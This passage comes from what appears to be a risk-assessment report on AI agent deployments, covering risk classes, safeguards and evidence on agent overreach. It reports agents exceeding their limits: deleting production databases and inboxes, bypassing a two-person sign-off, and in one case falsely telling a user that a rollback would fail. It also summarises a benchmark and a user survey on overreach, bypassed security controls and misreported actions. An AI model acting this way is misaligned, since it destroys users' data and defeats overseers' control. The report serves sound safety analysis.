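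The rule also gives owners a strong reason to estimate the worst outcome at $900 million instead of $1.1 billion. No table can remove that incentive, but the company can treat estimates just below a limit as above it.

### Four deployments

The shop's chatbot can read only the returns policy. With the invented figures from the discussion of low-stakes decisions, a full week of wrong answers would cost the shop at most $84,000 before staff corrected the chatbot. Nobody checks the replies, but the outcome is minor, so the chatbot is in Class 1.

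The software company first tries its coding agent on a sealed test machine with no network connection, logins or customer data. Staff can rebuild the machine if the agent wrecks it, so an experiment that stays there is in Class 1. But the company also wants to use the agent's repair scripts, which an engineer reads and then runs on the production servers. A bad script could delete the customer records and cause a $50 million loss. That loss is rated severe, but the deployment is in Class 2 because the engineer checks each script. It would be in Class 3 if the engineer ran the scripts without reading them.

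Later the company gives the same agent production credentials and lets it repair servers overnight. The model and the worst loss are unchanged, but nobody reads the scripts before they run, so this deployment is in Class 3. It might be in Class 4 if hospitals or payment companies depend on those servers, because the assessor then has to include their losses and any harm to patients.

The last agent opens and closes circuit breakers for an electricity company that serves three million people, and an operator approves each action. In the worst credible outcome, the agent disconnects several power lines in the wrong order on a freezing evening. The remaining lines overload, protective equipment disconnects them too, and the blackout spreads. If it lasts for days, the loss of heating and home medical equipment could kill more than 50 people. The agent is in Class 4, even with a careful operator.

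The next table compares these classes with the results of Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula. We assume that a person reviews the sealed agent's logs daily and that the agent has two tools for reversible changes. The production and grid agents each have at least four tools for irreversible changes.

| Deployment | Class | Impact | Autonomy | Tool score | R | Tier under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
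| Shop chatbot | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Lowest |
| Coding agent on a sealed machine | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 11.0 | Lowest |
| Coding agent with production credentials | 3 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 35.0 | Top |
| Grid agent with operator approval | 4 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 14.0 | Lowest |

The formula puts the grid agent in the same tier as the chatbot. If the electricity company switched off approvals, the agent's score would rise from 14 to the maximum of 38. The low score therefore depends on how carefully the operator checks each request.

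Under ARC, the production agent and the grid agent are both high-risk. Read literally, the rubric also makes the shop's chatbot high-risk, because anything "public-facing" scores a 3 for blast radius. But Liu and colleagues give customer-facing question-and-answer agents a 1 for blast radius and place them in the medium tier.

### Safeguards for each class

Each class keeps the safeguards of the classes below it and adds more.

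| Class | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1 | A named owner, an up-to-date inventory of permissions, activity logs, and regular checks on a sample of the system's work |
| 2 | Safety tests before release, including attempts at forbidden actions; an off switch; a tested way to undo mistakes; and regular tests of any approvers |
| 3 | Limits that the model cannot override, backups it cannot reach, prompt injection tests, automatic monitoring that can stop it, a gradual rollout, and a review by someone outside the project |
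| 4 | No live operation until outside experts have tested the system and its limits, staff have practised working without it, and the board has accepted the remaining risk in writing |

Several of these come from the existing schemes. Liu and colleagues reserve outside validation and possible board approval for their top tier. IMDA recommends gradual rollouts and blocking an action by default when no approver is available. It also prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. In one of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD is similarly building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it will not enable the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

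The order in which a company adds safeguards also matters. Under the military standard, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard by choosing a different design. If they can't, they try these measures in order:

1. Change the design to make the accident less severe or less likely.
2. Add devices that interrupt the accident.
3. Add warnings.
4. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

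For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying on the last group alone. Telling grid operators to check every request carefully is a procedure. A hard-wired interlock that blocks dangerous combinations of breaker movements is an engineered device, and it works even if an operator has stopped reading the requests. Suppose the agent cannot change the interlocks, and they limit the effects of any mistake to 2,000 homes. The assessor can then trace the worst outcome again and may find it severe instead of catastrophic. The deployment would move to Class 2 if the operator's checks are effective, or Class 3 if they aren't.

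The company can remove the production agent's permission to delete backups. This eliminates one route to the $50 million loss, whereas an alert would only notify an engineer that the backups were disappearing.

Companies will sometimes want to skip a safeguard because it is slow or expensive. As the military does with unfinished checks, the company should record the missing safeguard as an accepted risk, signed by someone senior enough to answer for the worst outcome. The military also requires a representative of the people who will use the equipment to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

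### What voids a class

A risk class applies only to the deployment the assessor examined. Military programme offices review hazards for as long as equipment is in service, accounting for changes to its software, hardware, connections, users and missions. They must also have a procedure for telling risk staff about such changes. Companies need the same procedure for AI agents, whose owners can change them in minutes.

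**A new model or new instructions.** A provider can update a model without its customers doing anything. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent after such an update until it passed its tests again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. They also treat a change to the agent's standing instructions as a new model. Their software suspends the agent if the digital fingerprint of its current instructions differs from that of the approved ones. Suspending every chatbot after every update would be excessive, so a Class 1 system can keep running while staff check a sample of its answers. In Classes 3 and 4, the company should stay on a fixed version of the model where the provider allows it, and test each new version before switching.

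A new tool or credential can change an application's risk class, as when the coding agent moved from Class 2 to Class 3 with no change to its model. The company's access system should therefore block new credentials for an agent until someone has updated the inventory. Removing a tool can also make the class invalid if the tool was a safeguard, such as the sensor that would have detected a fault.

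A manager can switch off an agent's approval requirements in one step, but users can also remove them gradually. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can last permanently for a project or command. Each permanent permission removes a future check. After 50 such permissions, the agent may do most of its work unsupervised, although nobody has changed its official autonomy level. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking again when a command looks suspicious.

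An approval step can also stay in place after reviewers have stopped reading the requests. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may only mean that the agent has improved, so the company still needs to test reviewers with fake dangerous requests. If reviewers approve too many of these, the application's risk class is no longer valid.

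Installing more copies of an agent can raise its risk class. Suppose a software supplier installs an agent at one customer, where the worst mistake would cost $2 million. Nobody checks its actions, so it is in Class 2. The supplier then installs it at 600 customers. All the copies share a model and instructions, so one bad update could make them all fail in the same way at once. The total loss would be $1.2 billion, which puts the deployment in Class 4. If the supplier updates ten customers at a time and waits to see whether problems appear before updating the next ten, a bad update would cost at most $20 million. That keeps the agent in Class 3, provided nothing else can make all the copies fail together.

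Someone has to track how many copies of an agent exist. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", where agents multiply without central management, and recommends a central register of their identities and permissions. The register should also show which agents work together. Under ARC, a group of agents gets the highest tier of any member, but this can be too low because agents that exchange messages can combine their permissions. The assessor should rate such agents as one deployment.

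When a change voids a class, the company should return the agent to its last approved setup until someone has reassessed it. If that isn't possible, for example because the provider has withdrawn the old model, a Class 3 or 4 agent should stay off until then.

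## The case that most applications carry little catastrophic risk

A company with 300 AI deployments could hardly afford Class 4 safeguards for all of them, and many people think it would rarely need them. They argue that most consumer and business applications could not cause a catastrophe even if they failed badly.

### The argument

The argument comes down to three premises:

1. A catastrophe needs a path, which is a sequence of events leading from a system's output to mass harm.
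2. Most applications have no such path, or people and institutions stand in it and would stop the harm.
3. People notice most of the errors these applications make and can reverse them, so small harms don't build up into a large one.

If all three are true, most applications carry little catastrophic risk.

An email provider's spam filter is a good example of an application with little catastrophic risk, because it can only label messages. A wrong label might make someone miss a job offer or let a scam through. Even if a bad update hid a billion messages at once, users would complain within hours, and the messages would still be in their spam folders.

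Software that suggests drug doses to a chain of hospitals is a harder case, because one faulty update could raise the dose for thousands of patients. The argument here relies on doctors, pharmacists and nurses catching the error. They would probably question a tenfold overdose but might miss a smaller one.

The spam filter is safe even if nobody monitors it, but the dosing software's safety depends on how well people check it. Those people can miss a lot, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Anyone who calls an application safe should therefore say whether it has no way to cause mass harm or whether people prevent it from doing so.

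The argument is also about the number of dangerous applications, not the total risk. Suppose 9,990 of a country's 10,000 deployments (99.9%) have no path to a catastrophe. If each of the other ten independently has a 1% chance of causing one each year, the country still has almost a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe a year.

### Who holds it, and why

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect organisations to be slow to trust AI with important decisions, because a system would first have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic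 laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave a similar robot a more dangerous job.

The evidence comes partly from a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these uses relied on decades-old statistical methods, not modern AI. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only gradually. Regulators also helped. Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo, partly because it lost its licence.

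The health software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why people adopt complex models slowly in medicine. It is less reassuring than their other examples because it also shows that a system can pass its early tests and still fail where patients depend on it.

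People who make this case expect most of the damage from AI accidents to be local, as with nuclear power, which gives governments good reason to regulate AI use in their own countries. This seems less true of widely used software. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, reached customers around the world at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor make several exceptions themselves. They leave out military AI and accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause "catastrophically widespread data loss", though they see such concentrated power as the bigger problem. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent, a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether it is above zero. Their account of social media, where people struggled to trace harms to the product and regulators acted slowly, is a counterexample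 to the premise that people notice most errors.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan predicted that AI capabilities would keep improving quickly, but that human and organisational change would limit how fast society is transformed. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central to managing AI risks. The low-risk argument relies on people and institutions to stop harm, so if they are right, some of the protections it depends on may be weak or missing.

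European officials make similar claims. The European Commission puts the "vast majority" of AI systems used in the EU in its category of minimal or no risk, which includes spam filters and AI-enabled video games. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, states that "most AI systems do not pose risks". In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds product suggestions and customer service chatbots to the Commission's examples.

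These officials are describing the AI Act's tiers, which the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page keeps separate from the systemic risks of the most advanced models. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, not by everything they could do, so a system rated as no threat to one person's safety might still be able to threaten 50 people's.

Many people who think most applications are harmless also want governments to regulate uses instead of models. Narayanan and Kapoor support this approach, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. They argue that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. For instance, a request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or for phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the phishing without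 restricting the model.

In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas compares a student's tic-tac-toe program with the software that controls a nuclear reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already regulates reactor software, but nobody would regulate the tic-tac-toe program. Arkoudas likewise wants each sector's regulator to deal with specific harms from AI, and considers the EU's four tiers too general to be useful.

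Arkoudas also argues that AI gets too much attention, since errors in conventional software have caused havoc that "dwarfs any damage caused by AI technology". But the comparison also means that ordinary business software can do enormous damage, and an AI system with the same access could presumably do as much.

### What agents do with their tools

In its February 2026 study of what agents were doing, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message.

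Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, using the conversation so far and the agent's standing instructions. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. They found that:

- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval
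- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer

Few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy. The table shows some of the extremes.

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
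| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking automatically that a system was working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it can't tell whether the trades were real. If many of these calls were tests or simulations, the dangerous share is even smaller than it looks. Many of the agents working most independently were doing routine jobs like sending meeting reminders, which also supports the low-risk argument.

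However, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. Most may have been harmless, because an email to a customer is irreversible but not serious. The percentage alone doesn't show whether any of them could have destroyed a company's records.

The researchers also scored each API call separately, because they couldn't reliably link calls into longer sessions. Small risks per call can add up over a long job. If a job takes 100 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action is about 55%. This isn't an estimate for a typical job, because irreversible calls probably cluster in certain products. Scoring calls separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as the office assistant's route to other accounts through password-reset emails.

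Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample, and a coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times. An agent that makes one large payment a day would hardly appear.

Rare actions are even harder to find. If a dangerous kind of call happens once in a million calls, a random sample of this size has about a 37% chance of missing it. Anthropic also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an agent that only one electricity company uses would not appear as its own cluster, even if the sample included a few of its calls.

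Averages can hide serious cases in the remaining clusters. The cluster for fixes to live web applications could include both a hobbyist's page and a payment service that thousands of shops depend on. A bad fix might also look reversible because the company can withdraw it, even though withdrawing it doesn't undo the damage already done.

Claude's judgement is another source of error. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the customer data, but they checked Claude's scores against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

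Human involvement also appeared to fall as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The 67% figure probably matters more for catastrophic risk.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, half of all turns (the periods between Claude starting work and stopping) lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users had joined.

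Users also approved fewer actions individually as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users were still watching the work and stepping in when necessary, because they interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But experienced users may have interrupted more often because they were doing harder work.

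Developers can reasonably supervise AI programming by watching and interrupting it, because they can test the code and restore an earlier version. This approach is less suitable for a system whose first mistake could be irreversible. For example, a user who notices a wrong payment can stop the next one but may not recover the first.

These figures are already old for such a fast-changing product. In a later report covering sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Automatic checks have also since become the default, so people probably approve a smaller share of actions now.

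### What the available tools are for

Stein studied the tools that developers build for agents rather than how agents use them. The study covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Developers distribute the tools in packages called servers, which may each contain several tools.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. In an O\*NET survey, workers rated how much their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein treated occupations scoring below 50 out of 100 as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes.

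Most action tools, which can change something outside the model, supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Some high-stakes tools managed medication, filed taxes and navigated drones. But tools for high-stakes occupations usually did the less critical parts of the job. Medical tools might process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

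The scores are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, although they seem to support the claim that companies keep AI away from their most dangerous work. The survey asked about the usual effects of a worker's decisions, not the worst possible ones. A systems administrator might usually make decisions such as giving a colleague access to a shared folder, but the same job can include permission to delete every customer record. The software company's cloud agent has that permission, and these scores would probably still class it as medium-stakes.

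Stakes also explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations in the number of action tools. If caution were the main thing keeping agents out of high-stakes work, the relationship would probably be stronger. But many other factors affect how many tools an occupation has, including how much of its work happens on a computer.

Agents that can only read quickly became much less typical. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, and tools for open-ended environments, such as web browsers, rose from 41% to 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. Stein's results don't clearly contradict them, because software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of server downloads.

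Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and these figures are counts of installations, some of which may be developers just trying a server out. Stein also had to assume that every tool on a server was used equally.

The absence of private tools is a bigger gap. A bank or electricity company that connects an agent to its most important systems would probably build the connection itself and keep it private. Stein therefore describes the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The missing tools may well include many of the most dangerous ones.

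There is some evidence that organisations limit their agents. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. That supports the premise that people can intervene before an agent does serious harm, although a step limit would not prevent harm that takes only one step, such as deleting a database.

### Official counts of high-risk uses

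US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They classed 445 of these (12.3%) as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The other 87.7% might seem to support the argument that most applications carry little catastrophic risk.

But the inventory leaves out some of the uses most relevant to catastrophic risk. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report theirs, and other agencies can omit national security uses.

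Agencies also rate their own uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. It found 32 that were classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but were no longer in the top category a year later, including one that helps sort threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. That may be true of a tool that only sorts threats, but if it puts a real threat at the bottom of the list, an agent may not read it in time.

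More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders can't check whether anyone is in a position to stop these systems from causing harm. However, Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known status were still in testing or earlier stages, which fits the view that organisations adopt AI gradually.

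An AI use can be classed as "high-impact" without posing a catastrophic risk. The Department of Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses include a call-centre voice bot and a security tool that detects unusual behaviour and responds automatically. The voice bot could badly delay someone's benefits, but it is hard to see how it could kill 50 people in one incident. The security tool might be able to, if it can disconnect equipment that many patients depend on.

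Estimates for the EU vary more. In 2021, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission predicted that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In March 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, classified a sample of systems under drafts of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were low-risk, but couldn't place the other 40%. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%.

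A later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used public descriptions to examine 628 German AI startups. An AI model helped classify the startups' products, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate doesn't apply to German AI startups, but the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest use. The startups had 2,451 uses in total, or about four each. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since a company that sells one hiring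 tool may well sell another.

| Source | What it counted | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | All AI applications, as a prediction | 5–15% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | A sample of AI systems | 18–58% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | German startups, by their riskiest use | 25.4% |

None of these figures can be used as an estimate of the share of applications that could cause a catastrophe. They include CV filters, which makes them too high, and may leave out cloud agents, which would make them too low. Nobody has measured the size of either error.

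### Gaps in the evidence and paths to harm

People who hold the low-risk argument can accept all these criticisms and still have a good reply, which is that gaps in the surveys don't make harmless applications dangerous. Anthropic's sample may miss rare actions, and electricity companies may have private tools that Stein never saw, but a spam filter still has no way to kill anyone. Better surveys would only show how many dangerous deployments exist.

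This reply works for applications with no path to mass harm. It also makes the claim about "most" applications hard to overturn, because hidden dangerous deployments would have to outnumber all the spam filters, game characters, product recommenders and simple chatbots, which seems very unlikely.

The reply is much weaker for the hospitals' dosing software. That software could already cause mass harm, and patients' safety depends on whether pharmacists notice a wrong dose. Evidence that people approve dangerous requests, or that a survey has overstated their involvement, is therefore directly relevant. The reply also doesn't show that the total risk is small, since ten dangerous deployments were enough in the imaginary country.

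Someone also has to look for a path to catastrophe before concluding that there isn't one. The Bundesnetzagentur's view of customer service chatbots is right about the shop's chatbot as long as it can only search the returns policy, but it might be wrong about a chatbot that can reset passwords for a hospital's staff. The search also has to include what people could do with a system's answers, because a chatbot with no tools might still help someone make a weapon.

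A company that uses the argument to justify a low risk class should therefore record which reason it relies on. If it claims that there is no path, it needs the traced worst outcome and the inventory of permissions as evidence. If it relies on people to block the path, it needs to test how reliably they do so. The hospitals could enter overdoses for fictitious patients and count how many the pharmacists catch.

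## The case that broad permissions change the assessment

The low-risk argument is most convincing for applications with no path to mass harm. Critics reply that broad permissions can give an agent such a path even when its job is ordinary. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's permissions limit what it can do. Its purpose doesn't.
2. Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions.
3. An agent can finish a harmful action before anyone has time to check it.
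4. The worst credible outcome therefore depends on what the agent can reach, whatever its job.

The first step is hard to dispute, because a server that receives a valid login and a delete command will delete the data, even if they come from an agent deployed to send meeting reminders. The second and third steps need evidence, because a stakes rating counts only credible outcomes. If agents always kept to their instructions, or if people could always stop them in time, a company could give an invoice agent an administrator's login without adding much risk.

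### Accidents in ordinary products

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". The agent was supposed to be working on a development version, but it could also change the production database, and the freeze did not block it. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

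PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident in April 2026. Its coding agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task when it wiped the company's data to "fix" a problem, causing an outage of more than 30 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, at first believed much of the data was permanently lost. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes him as saying that customers had lost three months of reservations, because the newest backups were in the same storage volume as the live data.

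The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token (a kind of password for programs) on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but its setup process did not make it obvious which to choose. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

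The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered all the data and then added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the delay as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Crane and Railway each had a reason to blame the other, but neither account depends on anyone having told the agent to delete a database.

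Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, is the researcher in Yan's example whose agent ignored an instruction to confirm before acting. In February 2026, she connected the agent, OpenClaw, to her email. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she had first tested it on a small "toy" set of emails. She then gave it her whole inbox, with permission to delete messages. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

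*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports "hundreds". The likely cause was the size of the real inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills a model's working memory, the agent compresses the earlier text to continue. Yue's instruction seems to have been lost in that compression. A small test could not have revealed this problem, because it appears only when the text exceeds the model's working memory.

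In 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never used Kiro.

In the worst reported outcome, from October 2026, an agent with access to a production server wiped a TV show's finished season, leaving the show unable to air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, identifies the show as a Swedish reality competition.

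None of these cases involved a use of AI that would appear on a list of dangerous purposes. The permissions were write access to a production database, an account-wide token, delete rights over an inbox, an engineer's login and access to a production server.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 695 incidents from two public databases. What people could see, stop or undo depended on the system's setup as well as the model, so the same model could fail differently at the same task if it was set up differently. Because the databases collect publicly reported failures, they are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often. The same is true of the 188 cases in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software.

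### How often agents overreach under pressure

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present AuthorizationBench, a test of how often agents exceed their authority. They began with 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would be overreach.

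In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, but does not authorise it to post from the user's account. In one run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix. A test that checked only whether the agent solved the problem would have counted this run as a success.

The researchers turned the 44 cases into simulated tasks and made 242 more by changing the setting, the consequences or the source of pressure. The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including office work, finance and healthcare. Every task can be finished in an authorised way, but the simulation never blocks the unauthorised action. Four models attempted each task at low and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it acts). They did this in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for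 a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

Agents overreached in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The table shows how it varied with other conditions.

| Condition | Overreach | Compared with | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% | It does no direct harm | 20.8% |
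| Malicious text in the task | 17.6% | Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Agent asked its user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent did not ask | 21.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, so a company can't count on a higher effort setting to prevent overreach.

The second comparison matters most for catastrophic risk, because overreach would be much less worrying if agents did it only when it was harmless. Across 91 matched pairs of tasks, the difference in overreach between harmful and harmless actions was not statistically significant. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly held back more when the action would do harm. However, "direct harm" here means ordinary safety and privacy harms, such as leaking a file. Agents might be more careful with a water utility's valves, but the benchmark did not test this.

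In the third comparison, ordinary pressure from sources such as saved notes, workspace files and messages from other people led to more overreach than malicious text did. The difference was statistically significant across 87 pairs. Defences against prompt injection, such as Meta's rule of two, would therefore fail to prevent much of the overreach.

Agents asked their user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Agents that asked were still more likely to stay within limits after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work, but this doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, whereas people in Yan's experiment approved about 40% of overreaching actions even when they saw every request. Asking would therefore probably help less in an office than in the simulation.

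The rate of overreach also varied with the harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A company that changes only the harness should therefore test the deployment again.

These percentages don't measure how often agents overreach in daily use. Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them, but that holds only for tasks like those in their study. They chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, then added pressure and left the unauthorised action available. A shop owner who gives an agent 100 routine emails to answer should not expect 19 cases of overreach.

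The benchmark could also miss some overreach. It counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers listed in advance, and each run had a five-minute limit, so it could hardly reproduce a failure like Yue's, which needed a long session. An AI model judged the runs, which seems to have worked well, since a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overreach in 97.

### What users complain about

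Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures in everyday use. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used an AI model to find posts about an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

| Group | Share | Categories |
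|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using far more resources than the task needed (9.1%), stopping early (4.5%) |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course of work (11.5%), making an unsuitable plan (1.8%), failing to adapt to changes (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Giving a false account of its actions (10.3%), of its environment (3.2%), of its tools (3.1%) or of its sources (0.8%) |
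| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%), taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%), bypassing security controls (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), leaving its assigned role (0.8%), misusing sub-agents (0.6%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), agreeing with the user against the evidence (1.4%), excessive flattery or apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
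| Exposing information | 2.5% | One category |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | One category |

The failures most relevant to the permissions argument are acting outside the task, taking consequential steps without asking, and bypassing security controls. Together they make up 13.0% of the failures. Most of the rest wasted time or money, which fits the view that ordinary products are low-risk.

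These are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that did its job. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often Reddit users reported each failure and how many participants had experienced it. Of the 17 people asked about agents bypassing security controls, five had seen it happen, and of the 14 asked about exposed information, one had experienced it. These groups are too small for precise estimates.

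The survey weakens one premise of the low-risk argument, that people notice most errors. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Errors are even harder to notice when a user asks the agent what happened and gets a false answer, as Lemkin did.

Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31.4% of the total to 20.7% over the 18 months. Models have probably become better at following instructions, but the share may also have fallen because complaints about stopping and resources grew.

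### Speed and repetition

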